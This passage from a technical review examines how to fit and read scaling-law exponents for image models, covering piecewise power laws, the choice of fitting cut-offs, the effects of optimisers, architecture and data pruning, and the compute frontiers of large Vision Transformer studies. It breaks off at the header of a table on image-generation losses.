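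They also tried a correction factor, aiming for a score somewhat above the real target. They chose the smallest margin that met every target on CIFAR-10, then applied it to the other datasets. The table shows the power law's results on ImageNet for the target where it fell furthest short.

| Rounds allowed | Data collected, as a share of the data needed | With the correction factor |
|---|---|---|
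| 1 | 43% | 116% |
| 3 | 77% | 110% |
| 5 | 85% | 107% |

With five rounds of collection and the correction, using the power law, logarithm or algebraic root led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the data needed, across all targets and datasets tested. With a single round, the correction can make the estimate worse. For the bird's-eye maps, the power law's estimate was 42% too low without the correction and at least 24 times the data needed with it.

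A team with only one round left can compare the estimates from several formulas. In image classification, the true requirement fell between the lowest and highest estimates more than 80% of the time. But the range can be too wide to help with a budget. For three-dimensional detection, estimates made from 10% of the data ranged from 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement.

### A piecewise power law for very small datasets

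The bias from near-guessing points is worst when a team has only a handful of images per category. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, proposed a formula for this case. Up to a switch point N, log E follows a quadratic curve in log x, and beyond N it follows a straight line:

log E = p + q log x + r (log x)² for x up to N

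log E = s − b log x for x above N

The two parts must meet at N with the same slope. This fixes b = −(q + 2r log N) and s = p − r (log N)², so only p, q, r and N have to be fitted. The function has no error floor. Its exponent for large datasets depends on the curve fitted to small datasets and on N, so a wrong N gives a wrong exponent.

Many values of N fit a few small runs about equally well, so Jain and colleagues used other datasets to choose N. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate N from the early points of a learning curve. They left each dataset out of the forest's training data when testing on it.

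They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on 16 classification datasets. For most datasets, they fitted the curve to results from training on one to five images per category, then tested it against results from training on 10% to 100% of the full dataset. They repeated the comparison with fits to larger shares of the data. The table gives the average gap between predicted and measured accuracy, in percentage points.

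| Formula | Fitted to a few images per category | Fitted to 30% of the data | Fitted to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 9.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Pure power law | 9.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Piecewise power law | 5.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The piecewise formula beat the power law with a floor on 12 of the 16 datasets in the few-image test. It also cut the average forecast error on ten object-detection datasets from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Adding a floor helped little in any column, and it made the 30% forecasts worse, probably because such short ranges contain little information about c.

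On three of the 16 datasets, the power law with a floor overestimated the data requirement more than 1,000-fold. The piecewise formula also overestimated it greatly, so Jain and colleagues limited each round of collection to sizes where three standard deviations of the predicted accuracy stayed within five points. In one example, the power law's estimate was 12 times the data needed, and the piecewise formula's was 1.9 times. With the limit, the figure fell to 1.2 times after two rounds of collection.

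Jain and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR tests of Mahmood and colleagues, training ResNet-18 from scratch on 2% to 10% of the data. The power law did better than the arctangent, with prediction errors of 0.9 points against 2.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 against 19.4 on CIFAR-100. In the earlier study, the power law did worse, with errors of 39.0 points against 8.0 on CIFAR-10 and 34.4 against 13.3 on CIFAR-100. Jain and colleagues caution that they used different subsets and a different training recipe. They also fitted error instead of accuracy. Because the ranking reversed on the same two datasets, the arctangent's lead on ImageNet is not a good reason to prefer it in general.

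### Slopes that weaken in image reconstruction

In *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, Klug and Heckel (2023) found the large-end bias at much smaller dataset sizes. They trained networks to remove artificial noise from photographs, using 100 to 100,000 photographs, and to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete measurements, using 50 to 50,000 scans. They chose the best network size for each training set and fitted separate power laws to the early and late parts of each curve.

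| Task and network | Slope for small training sets | Slope for larger ones | Where the slope changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal, U-Net (a convolutional network) | 0.0048 | 0.0019 | About 6,000 images |
| Noise removal, SwinIR (a transformer) | 0.0050 | 0.0017 | A few thousand images |
| MRI, U-Net | 0.0072 | 0.0026 | 2,500 to 5,000 images |

These slopes describe how image quality rises, so they are not comparable with b. For noise removal, quality is measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is already a logarithm of the squared error. At about 32 decibels, a slope of 0.0048 corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.035 for squared error, and a slope of 0.0019 to roughly 0.014.

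Klug and Heckel checked whether the curve had flattened because the networks were too small. Larger U-Nets brought no improvement on the training sets where it had flattened. The largest SwinIR networks were still improving with size, but by too little to restore the early slope. More varied photographs didn't help either. A U-Net trained on 10,000 images from mixed sources scored 32.239 decibels, compared with 32.252 for one trained on ImageNet images alone.

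The slope can change even when learning has not entered a new regime. Klug and Heckel analysed a simple linear denoiser whose lowest possible error they could calculate. The error above that minimum followed an approximate power law, but the slope of the total error was smaller because noise destroys information that more training data cannot restore. The lowest possible error for real photographs is unknown, so Klug and Heckel fitted the total error.

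### Choosing a cut-off

Plotting the local exponents before fitting shows whether one slope can describe the data. R² (the share of the variation that the fit accounts for) can be high even when the slope changes substantially. The straight line through all eight ViT-L/16 points has an R² of 0.94, although the local exponent falls by a factor of five across those points.

Local exponents are noisy when neighbouring points are close together. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports them for small image networks, measured against the number of parameters. In one family of networks, the local exponent fell smoothly from 0.23 to 0.10. In another, it went from 0.44 to 0.08 and back to 0.23 between successive small widths. Jumps like these need to be checked with repeated runs or wider spacing before they are interpreted as changes of regime.

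The next check is to refit the curve, dropping one point at a time from the small end and then from the large end. If runs with near-chance error were distorting the slope, b will rise as they are removed and then settle. If b keeps changing, as it does for ViT-L/16, the range has no single exponent and the report should give all the fitted values. Dropping the largest runs is useful only as a test, since they are closest to the dataset sizes being forecast.

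A quicker method is to split the range in half on the logarithmic axis and fit each half separately. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) did this with measurements taken during training. The slope was smaller in the later half in every case, even though each half covered only about a factor of two.

Dropping points and refitting requires more points than many image studies have. *Universal scaling of fluctuations and correlations across the superfluid transition* (2026) applied the same check to a physical phase transition. Some of the fitted exponents stabilized once the distorted points near the transition were dropped, but dropping many more made the error bars much larger. In a study with six runs, dropping two from each end leaves only two points, which a straight line can always fit exactly.

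The choice of cut-off also must not depend on the exponent it gives. According to the sea-temperature study, researchers should choose the fitting range before they look at the exponents. For a forecast, they can choose the range whose fit best predicts the largest runs available for fitting, which is how Caballero and colleagues choose the number of breaks.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, hindsight made the method look much more accurate. Choosing the switch point N by how well it predicted the largest of the five small subsets gave an average miss of 7.4 points, and the random forest gave 5.8. Choosing N by looking at the large runs gave 3.8, but those runs aren't available in a real forecast.

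A cut-off from one dataset may not suit another. Power-law improvement began at about 25 images per category on ImageNet, but Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, started their fit at 100 per category, or 900 photographs of nine kinds of plant. They stated the cut-off and the range, so readers can test other choices. They also found that results differed by up to 8% between fitting a line to the logarithms and fitting the curve directly. A small shift in b after dropping a point may therefore be no larger than the effect of the fitting method.

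*(Mis)Fitting* found that such openness is uncommon. Researchers should report b, c and the forecast for every range they tried, along with the details that any published fit needs.

Fits to a short range can still help with rougher decisions. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted power laws to chest X-ray classifiers trained on small subsets, and the slope at 50 images correlated strongly with the performance they eventually reached. That could help a hospital decide which diagnoses are worth labelling more images for. The correlation doesn't establish how many images any one diagnosis needs, because forecasts can correlate strongly with the results and still all be several points too high.

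## Whether the training optimiser, architecture or data selection changes the exponent

A new training optimiser, network design or way of choosing images can lower the constant a, raise the exponent b, or both. Lowering a cuts the excess error by the same percentage at every dataset size, while raising b cuts it by a larger percentage as the dataset grows. The table starts from the invented curve with b = 0.3 and c = 0, then either lowers a by 10% or raises b to 0.33.

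| Training images | Original error | Error with a 10% lower | Error with b = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 10 million | 25.1% | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| 100 million | 12.6% | 11.3% | 10.9% |
| 1 billion | 6.3% | 5.7% | 5.1% |

The method with the lower coefficient a reduces error as much as using 1.4 times as many images would, at every dataset size. The method with the higher exponent b reduces error as much as using 1.3 times as many images would at 10 million, and twice as many at a billion. Someone who compared the two methods only at 10 million images would choose the worse one for a billion.

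A method that lowers the floor c also makes the total error fall more steeply, so a fit with c set to zero will give a higher b even if the true exponent is unchanged.

### The claim of 2017

Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures and training optimisers lower the learning curve without changing its exponent. Their only direct comparison of optimisers used language models that predict text one character at a time. With SGD, which steps down the gradient of the loss on each batch, the exponent for dataset size was 0.0936. With Adam, which also rescales the step for each weight, it was 0.0954, and the loss was about 5% lower. Over the 400-fold range of training set sizes they used, the difference in exponent changes the loss by 1%. The 5% reduction matters more, because the curve is so shallow that SGD would need about 1.7 times as much text to match it.

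The optimiser affected the size of the best network. Models trained with Adam needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters as those trained with SGD, and their best size grew as the dataset size to the power 0.92, compared with 0.78 for SGD. If compute is proportional to parameters times dataset size, the exponents against compute are about 0.053 for SGD and 0.050 for Adam, the reverse of their order against dataset size.

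Hestness and colleagues' evidence on architecture also comes from text and speech. Two quite different speech recognisers had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. For two kinds of word-level language model, the paper's main text describes the exponents as almost identical, at 0.0656, but its appendix lists 0.066 and 0.070. For images, they tested only ResNets, all trained with the same optimiser, a version of SGD with momentum (which carries over part of each earlier step), so their study did not test their claim about exponents on images.

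### Larger networks and steeper curves

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* reports the opposite pattern for image networks. After pretraining on JFT-300M, the larger of two networks had the larger exponent for few-shot ImageNet error in all three families compared: ResNets, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers (which process image patches using only fully connected layers). The larger network had three to eight times as many parameters as the smaller one.

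This ordering held under both the power law with a floor and M4, and M3 gave nearly the same values as the power law with a floor. The direction of the effect therefore does not depend on the formula, at least among those that include a floor. The ordering did not hold for language models, where M4 gave smaller exponents for larger models.

The horizontal axis in these fits is images seen, so the exponents describe how much a network gains from longer training. The 2017 claim is about dataset size, with the best network chosen at each size. In fits against dataset size, the choice of formula can change which network has the larger exponent. In the results of Zhai and colleagues discussed earlier, going from ViT-B/16 to the larger L/16 raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.09 if the fit has no floor (c = 0), but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.56 if the fit includes one.

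Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, tested how architecture affects scaling with dataset size. They trained Wide ResNets, which have more filters per layer than standard ResNets, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Changing the depth from 10 to 40 layers had little effect on the slope. Widening the layers, by factors of 1 to 12, steepened the slope only up to a certain width.

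A network's error floor could explain this result. A narrow network's error starts to level off within the range of dataset sizes, which makes a straight line fitted to its total error less steep. A wider network levels off later, and once that point is beyond the largest subset, extra width no longer changes the slope. If so, the 2017 claim could still hold for image networks that are large enough for their data, even though a comparison that includes undersized networks would seem to refute it.

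### Random-feature models and the number of training steps

Two papers from 2026 examined whether newer training optimisers change the exponent, but neither used image models. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) used random-feature regression, a simplified model in which the network's internal features are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. It measured the exponent for the number of features, which corresponds to model size, not dataset size.

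Ramani and Jain's artificial inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and the variance in the i-th dimension is i^(-(1+s)). A larger s concentrates the variation in fewer dimensions. Plain gradient descent learns slowly in dimensions with little variation, and preconditioned methods rescale the steps to even out the learning speeds. They compared plain gradient descent with four alternatives, including simplified stand-ins for AdamW (a common version of Adam) and for Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of each layer's update across directions. Each fit used five model sizes from 200 to 5,000 features, with results averaged over ten seeds. The table gives the exponents with their 95% intervals.

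| Method | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 ± 0.041 | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 0.014 ± 0.027 |
| AdamW stand-in | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 0.052 ± 0.043 |
| Muon stand-in | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 0.221 ± 0.022 |
| Full natural gradient (exact solution) | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 0.205 ± 0.025 |

The intervals for gradient descent and the AdamW stand-in overlap in every column. The other two methods have clearly larger exponents at s = 1 and s = 2. The fits for gradient descent get worse as s grows, with R² falling from 0.99 to 0.25, so its smallest exponents come from fits to curves that are not power laws.

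The difference between the exponents, 0.118 and 0.314, comes from stopping gradient descent early. The problem is a linear regression with more data points than weights, so gradient descent would reach essentially the same solution as the full natural gradient if it ran long enough. Ramani and Jain stopped it after 2,000 steps, when its loss at s = 1 with 5,000 features was still 86% above that of the exact solution. If the two losses were close at 200 features, this gap would lower the exponent by log 1.86 / log 25, or 0.19, which is almost the whole difference.

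Ramani and Jain acknowledge that a limited training budget accounts for part of the effect, and describe their exponents as those of finite training. Such exponents can be useful, since nobody trains a large network to full convergence, but they depend on how the number of training steps grows with model size. Ramani and Jain also cite language-model experiments by Wen and colleagues in which the compute advantage of Muon and a similar optimiser over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters. A lasting improvement in the exponent would have made the advantage grow.

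### Separate fits for each optimiser

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained language models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers, in more than 250 runs. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each optimiser. They then tried a version in which all optimisers share the exponents, coefficients and floor:

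L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the floor. They fitted A, B, α, β and E to the AdamW runs, then fitted only ρ_N and ρ_D for each other optimiser. A ρ_D of 2 means that training on one token with that optimiser is as effective as training on two with AdamW. The table compares the two approaches for the data term. OLMo and Llama are the two language model families they trained.

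| Optimiser | Data exponent, separate fit | Floor, separate fit | ρ_D, OLMo models | ρ_D, Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
| Scion | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
| SOAP | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

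Taken literally, the separate fits imply that AdamW gains the most from extra data and that the irreducible loss depends on the optimiser. The second implication cannot be true if the irreducible loss is the entropy of the text. Volkova and colleagues found that a change in each term's exponent can be largely offset by a change in its coefficient, so very different pairs fit the same runs almost equally well.

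The separate exponents are also less certain than the table suggests. The ± values are the spread among refits that each leave out one run, so the refits share nearly all their data. The usual jackknife correction multiplies this spread by the square root of one less than the number of runs. With 17 runs per optimiser, for example, the values would be four times as large, and the gap between AdamW and Muon would be well within the uncertainty.

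Volkova and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models below one billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models. Sharing the exponents across optimisers more than halved the squared error of the predictions compared with fitting each optimiser separately. However, the shared formula fitted the measured runs worse, and its misfit for Muon was at least six times that of the separate fit. The shared formula is therefore a good choice for forecasting from few runs, but it can't show that optimisers leave the exponent unchanged, because it allows them to change only the coefficients.

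The theory in the same paper suggests instead that the optimiser can change the exponent. For gradient descent on an idealised quadratic loss, it gives a power law in the number of steps. Accelerated gradient descent, a version with momentum, raises the exponent by one. To reconcile this with the shared formula, Volkova and colleagues assume a transformation between the theoretical and measured losses that absorbs the change of exponent into ρ_D.

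No known study fits the data exponent of the same image model under two training optimisers, with each optimiser tuned separately at each dataset size. Comparing published curves can't isolate the optimiser's effect, because the curves differ in other ways too. For example, Hestness and colleagues trained their ResNets using SGD with momentum, while the ViT-B/16 curve in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* comes from training with Adam, but the architecture, dataset and horizontal axis also differ.

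### How uneven tuning imitates a change of exponent

The uneven tuning described earlier can make two optimisers seem to have different exponents. Suppose their curves are identical, with b = 0.3, when both are tuned at every dataset size. If one instead keeps the learning rate that suited one million images, and this raises its error by 10% at one billion, its exponent will appear to be 0.286.

The effect can be much larger. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) studied a single-layer classifier with 128 categories, trained on artificial data that never repeats. They split its loss into two parts, one that is high when the weights are too small for confident predictions and one that is high when the weights point in the wrong direction. Raising the learning rate shrinks the first part and enlarges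 the second.

With SGD, the confidence and direction parts of the loss both fall with the number of steps at an exponent of about one third. With Adam, the confidence part falls with an exponent of 0.48 and the direction part with an exponent of only 0.08. In longer training at a fixed learning rate, the part that falls more slowly eventually makes up most of the loss, and more data seems to bring almost no improvement with Adam.

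Tuning the learning rate and batch size removes the difference in exponent between SGD and Adam. Lee and colleagues tried 16 learning rates and eight batch sizes for each optimiser and took the lowest loss at each amount of data. The resulting exponent was 0.341 for both. The best learning rate for SGD hardly changed with the amount of data, while the best rate for Adam fell roughly in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the amount of data, so it was about 5.6 times lower with a thousand times as much data. Results for five more optimisers were also consistent with an exponent of one third. The model is far simpler than an image network, which learns its features and usually sees each image many times, but it shows how a study could find a large difference in exponent that comes only from how the optimisers were tuned.

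Image studies can check whether each optimiser is well tuned by trying several learning rates at both the smallest and the largest dataset size. If the best rate is at the edge of the range tried, the result for that dataset size isn't ready to include in the fit. The check matters most for newer optimisers. Volkova and colleagues cite work in which the gains from these optimisers disappeared when researchers scaled the settings incorrectly. In their own experiments, they tuned most settings only on the 50-million-parameter model and adjusted just the learning rate for larger models.

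### Exponents from the dimension of the data

One group of theories explains why the exponent might depend mainly on the images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, but most combinations of those numbers look like static. Real photographs may occupy a much smaller set that has only d independent directions of variation, called the data manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the loss falls with the number of parameters at an exponent of about 4/d. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to dataset size:

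1. If n training images are spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as n^(-1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as many images.
2. The network fits the training images exactly and is roughly linear between them. If the correct answer varies smoothly, the prediction error grows as the square of the distance.
3. Near its minimum, a smooth loss grows as the square of the prediction error, and therefore as the fourth power of the distance.
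4. The loss then falls as n^(-4/d), so b is about 4/d.

The formula gives b = 1 for four dimensions, 0.31 for 13 and 0.1 for 40. Small exponents would therefore reflect how many ways images can vary.

The argument assumes a network much larger than the dataset requires, labels without noise, and a loss that reaches zero when the network gives the right answers. The predicted curve therefore has no floor. The derivation also needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, and top-1 error is not smooth. Bahri and colleagues prove only that the loss falls at least as fast as n^(-1/d) under mild smoothness conditions, but they argue that the exponent should typically be 4/d.

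They tested the formula on artificial data labelled by a randomly initialised "teacher" network, which let them set d to anything from two to nine. "Student" networks trained on these labels had exponents close to 4/d. For standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, they estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points. They describe the relationship for these datasets as "less clear", so for now the formula cannot replace measuring b on images.

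Two other experiments support the idea that the images matter more than the task. Merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed the error but had no visible effect on the exponent. Adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 changed the exponent a lot.

The theory also predicts that when a network is small for its data, its error above its own floor should fall as 1/n, so b should be 1 whatever the dataset. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this with networks of about a thousand parameters. This may explain why Zhai and colleagues' two smaller Vision Transformers gave exponents of 1.00 and 0.99 when fitted with a floor, although three points per network are weak evidence. If so, a larger fitted exponent can be a sign that the network is too small.

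### Pruning the training set

Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent and suggested that changing it might require changing the data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) pursued this idea in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. Under a power law, each new random image reduces error by less than the one before, so many images must be nearly redundant. Removing them (data pruning) might make the curve steeper.

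The theory describes a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two categories with a flat boundary. A briefly trained perceptron scores each example by its distance from that perceptron's boundary. The method keeps a fraction f of the examples, usually the hardest ones, which lie closest to the boundary, and trains a new perceptron on them.

With f fixed, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, but then returns to a power law with exponent 1, the same as without pruning. Pruning at a constant rate therefore gives only a constant-factor gain in the long run. The error keeps falling faster than the power law only if f shrinks as the original dataset grows. The lowest achievable error for each number of examples kept then falls at least exponentially with that number.

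The horizontal axis here is the size of the pruned dataset. Keeping one million images at f = 10% requires a pool of ten million, so the steeper curve reduces training compute more than it reduces the number of images to collect. The theory also predicts that keeping the hardest examples hurts when the original dataset is small, because the classifier has not yet learned the basics, and that keeping the easiest examples is then better. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

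"Beyond neural scaling laws: beating power law scaling via data pruning" (Sorscher et al., 2022) reports error falling faster than a power law for ResNets trained on pruned versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On ImageNet, the main obstacle was finding a good way to score images when deciding which to keep. Most of the ten scoring methods compared did poorly, and the best took a lot of computation and needed a label for every image. Sorscher et al. therefore developed a method that needs less computation and no labels, and it performed about as well as the best.

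Earlier work had used scores from a large group of networks to choose 80% of ImageNet for training, without losing accuracy. Given the slope that Hestness and colleagues measured for top-1 error, randomly removing 20% of the images would raise the error by about 7%. The saving in data is useful, but a single pruned dataset can't show that the exponent has changed.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning cannot beat the power law, because it is generally unsuitable when it keeps 30% of the data or less, where performance drops sharply. This objection challenges the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, which requires the fraction kept, f, to keep shrinking. Sorscher and colleagues' results on image datasets show faster improvement over a limited range. A lasting change of exponent would need a scoring method that still works when it discards most of the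 pool.

### Filtering web images

Web images vary far more in quality than ImageNet images do. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied filtering for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They ranked 128 million image–caption pairs by how well the caption matched the image after masking any text in the image. They then trained a separate model for ten passes on each of the top four tenths of the ranking, which held about 12.8 million pairs each.

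Their formula is a power law in the number of samples seen, with a floor and an exponent that shrinks each time the data repeats. On the first pass, the exponent was 0.18 for the best of the four data groups and 0.10 for the worst. After the fourth pass, repeating the best group again was less useful than adding new data from the worst.

These exponents depend on Goyal and colleagues' choice to use the same a for every group, which forces all the curves to have the same excess error at x = 1. If two groups differed only in a, the fit would still give them different exponents. The result is good evidence that the groups differ in value, but it doesn't establish that better data has a steeper curve.

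The measured accuracies show the effect of repetition more clearly. The filter used to build LAION, a popular public dataset, keeps about 10% of the pool. After seeing 128 million samples, a model trained on the filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks, than one trained on the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on the whole pool was better. By then, the filtered model had seen each image-text pair about 35 times, and the unfiltered model had seen each three or four times.

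The best filter therefore depends on how long the model is trained. According to the fitted curves, ImageNet accuracy is highest when keeping the top 10% of the data up to 100 million samples seen, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that. A team that chose its filter using short runs would discard too much data for a long one. These thresholds apply to a pool of 128 million pairs, and Goyal and colleagues leave open whether the fitted constants would stay the same for a pool 100 times larger.

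## What the large studies of image models measured

Most of the large studies of image models plot their results against compute or images seen, so few of their exponents describe how error falls as the number of distinct images grows. A study that varies the number of images can easily vary the amount of training too.

### Logarithmic gains on JFT-300M

Sun and colleagues pretrained a 101-layer ResNet on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million JFT-300M images and on the full set. They tested the networks on object detection and semantic segmentation. On both tasks, the score rose by a roughly constant number of points each time the dataset grew by a constant factor, so they described the improvement as logarithmic. They plotted the trend but gave no fitted constants.

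Two of the detection scores also appear in their tables. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the networks received a score from 0 to 100 for finding each object and drawing an accurate box around it. The score was 31.9 after pretraining on 30 million images and 36.8 after 300 million. If 100 minus the score counts as the error, the error fell from 68.1 to 63.2, which is a local exponent of 0.03. A logarithm and a pure power law through these two points are almost the same curve:

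| Pretraining images | Score on the logarithm | Score on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| 95 million | 34.35 | 34.40 |
| 300 million | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 3 billion | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| 300 billion | 51.5 | 49.5 |

A power law with a small exponent is nearly the same as a logarithm over a short range, because x^(-b) equals e^(-b ln x), which is close to 1 − b ln x when b ln x is small. Here x is the dataset size divided by the smallest one. With b = 0.03 and a tenfold range, b ln x is at most about 0.07. The first term the logarithm omits is half the square of that, or less than 0.3% of the error, so no experiment on this range could tell the two formulas apart. They separate slowly beyond it, and the logarithm must eventually fail because it predicts scores above 100. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Mahajan and colleagues also found a logarithmic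 pattern in 2018, with images from Instagram, and the same caution applies to that result.

Training length also differed between the subsets. Sun and colleagues evaluated each network after four passes through its subset, so a network with ten times as many images also trained for ten times as many steps. On the full 300 million images, tripling the number of steps raised the detection score from 35.0 to 36.8. At that rate, ten times as many steps would add nearly four points, which is most of the 4.9-point gain from 30 million to 300 million images. In every run, the learning rate fell by 10% every three million steps, so training on 10 million images ended before the first drop, while training on 300 million ended at about 30% of the starting rate. The longer training and the lower final learning rate would both make the curve steeper than a curve for dataset size alone.

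Sun and colleagues expected a bias in the other direction, because they had chosen their settings from experience with a million images and thought better settings would show larger gains at every dataset size. Network size also affected the gains. Pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet improved the COCO score by 1.87 points for a 50-layer ResNet and by 3 points for a 152-layer one.

### The compute frontier of Vision Transformers

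Zhai and colleagues varied network size, dataset size and training length together. They used eleven Vision Transformers, with 5 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and trained most of them on 30 million to 3 billion JFT images for 20,000 to 4 million steps. A smaller set of runs used 1 to 13 million images from the public ImageNet-21k. The runs took from less than one TPUv3 core-day to more than 10,000. They measured each network's error on ImageNet, both after fine-tuning and with a few labelled images per category.

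The fitted law for the compute frontier is a shifted power law with a floor, E = a (C + d)^(-b) + c, where E is error and C is compute. The frontier was close to a straight line on log-log axes for over two orders of magnitude of compute and flattened at both ends.

Their published few-shot results have the same shape. The table lists the lowest ten-shot error near each tenfold step in compute. Compute is calculated from the arithmetic each network does per image and the number of images it processes in training. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network. The last two columns give results for the same networks and training lengths on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs sorted by breed.

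| Training compute (operations) | Network | Images seen | ImageNet error | Local exponent | Pets error | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^17 | s/28 | 82 million | 80.9% | | 62.1% | |
| 1.7 × 10^18 | S/32 | 250 million | 60.1% | 0.13 | 28.5% | 0.34 |
| 1.7 × 10^19 | B/28 | 490 million | 41.5% | 0.16 | 11.4% | 0.40 |
| 1.7 × 10^20 | B/16 | 1.6 billion | 27.6% | 0.17 | 5.9% | 0.28 |
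| 1.8 × 10^21 | L/16 | 4.9 billion | 20.3% | 0.13 | 3.7% | 0.20 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | g/14 | 8.2 billion | 16.1% | 0.12 | 2.7% | 0.16 |
| 5.9 × 10^22 | G/14 | 20.5 billion | 15.1% | 0.04 | 2.5% | 0.05 |

On ImageNet, the local exponent rises to 0.17 and then falls to 0.04. Fitting a power law with a floor to the last five errors gives an exponent of about 0.27 and a floor of about 12%, with a typical miss of 1.6%. These five errors don't determine either constant precisely. A floor of 10% with an exponent of 0.23, or a floor of 13% with an exponent of 0.33, raises the typical miss only to between 2% and 3%.

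The frontier is based on the fewest runs at its high-compute end. Only two networks were larger than L/16, both trained only on the three-billion-image dataset, and the largest, G/14, has a single published few-shot result. If another combination of model size and training length would have had lower error at 5.9 × 10^22 operations, the true frontier is lower there and the fitted floor is too high. G/14 was also trained on each image about seven times, so a shortage of new images may contribute to the flattening.

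The exponent depends heavily on the test, as the Pets columns show. In the second and third steps, the same networks improved more than twice as fast on Pets as on ImageNet. The law also fitted Pets poorly in the original study, and Zhai and colleagues suggested that either their models were not ideal or the law was not universal. Error on Pets is already so low that there is little room to measure further improvement. The best ten-shot error, 2.3%, came from a long run of g/14, and the larger G/14 did slightly worse.

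Some of the constants also depend on the training recipe. Zhai and colleagues found that a very strong penalty on the weights of the network's last layer improved few-shot accuracy but worsened performance on the pretraining task. Switching from JFT-300M to JFT-3B, with nothing else changed, improved ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point even before a network had finished its first pass through the smaller set. JFT-3B was therefore better as well as larger, so results from the two datasets should not be combined into one curve.

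The same formula fitted the ImageNet-21k runs, which used smaller datasets. Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that the formula generalises, but warned that their conclusions might not hold beyond the scale they studied or for networks other than Vision Transformers.

### Why a frontier exponent is not a dataset-size exponent

Compute grows about 345,000-fold from the first row of that table to the last. The number of images seen grows only 250-fold, and the rest of the increase comes from larger networks, which do about 1,400 times as much arithmetic per image. The frontier exponent relates the improvement to the whole increase in compute.

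A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the excess error is a sum of two power laws, one in the number of parameters N and one in the number of images D, with each image seen once:

excess = A N^(-p) + B D^(-b)

Compute is proportional to N times D. At the best split, both terms shrink in proportion, so N^p has to grow at the same rate as D^b. Solving for the excess as a function of compute C gives

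excess ∝ C^(-bp/(b+p))

If b and p are both 0.3, the frontier exponent is 0.15. Halving the excess error takes ten times as many images and a network ten times as large, which is 100 times the compute. A reader who mistook 0.15 for a dataset-size exponent would conclude that halving the excess error takes 100 times as many images.

The frontier law also leaves out the number of distinct images, because some runs repeat images and others stop before using the whole dataset.

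### Image generation, where the floor is a loss

The two kinds of law can contradict each other. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to generate images by predicting each colour value from the values before it. They used about 100 million web photographs, shrunk to 8, 16 or 32 pixels on a side, and networks with about ten thousand to about a billion parameters. They measured cross-entropy in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible colour values gives a cross-entropy of 5.55 nats per value.

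They fitted a power law plus a constant to the compute frontier and to the losses of networks trained nearly to convergence. They constrained the frontier curve to lie below all the measured points.

| Image size | Exponent b for compute | Exponent b for network size | Floor c per colour value | Floor c per image | Petaflop-days to come within 1 nat of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
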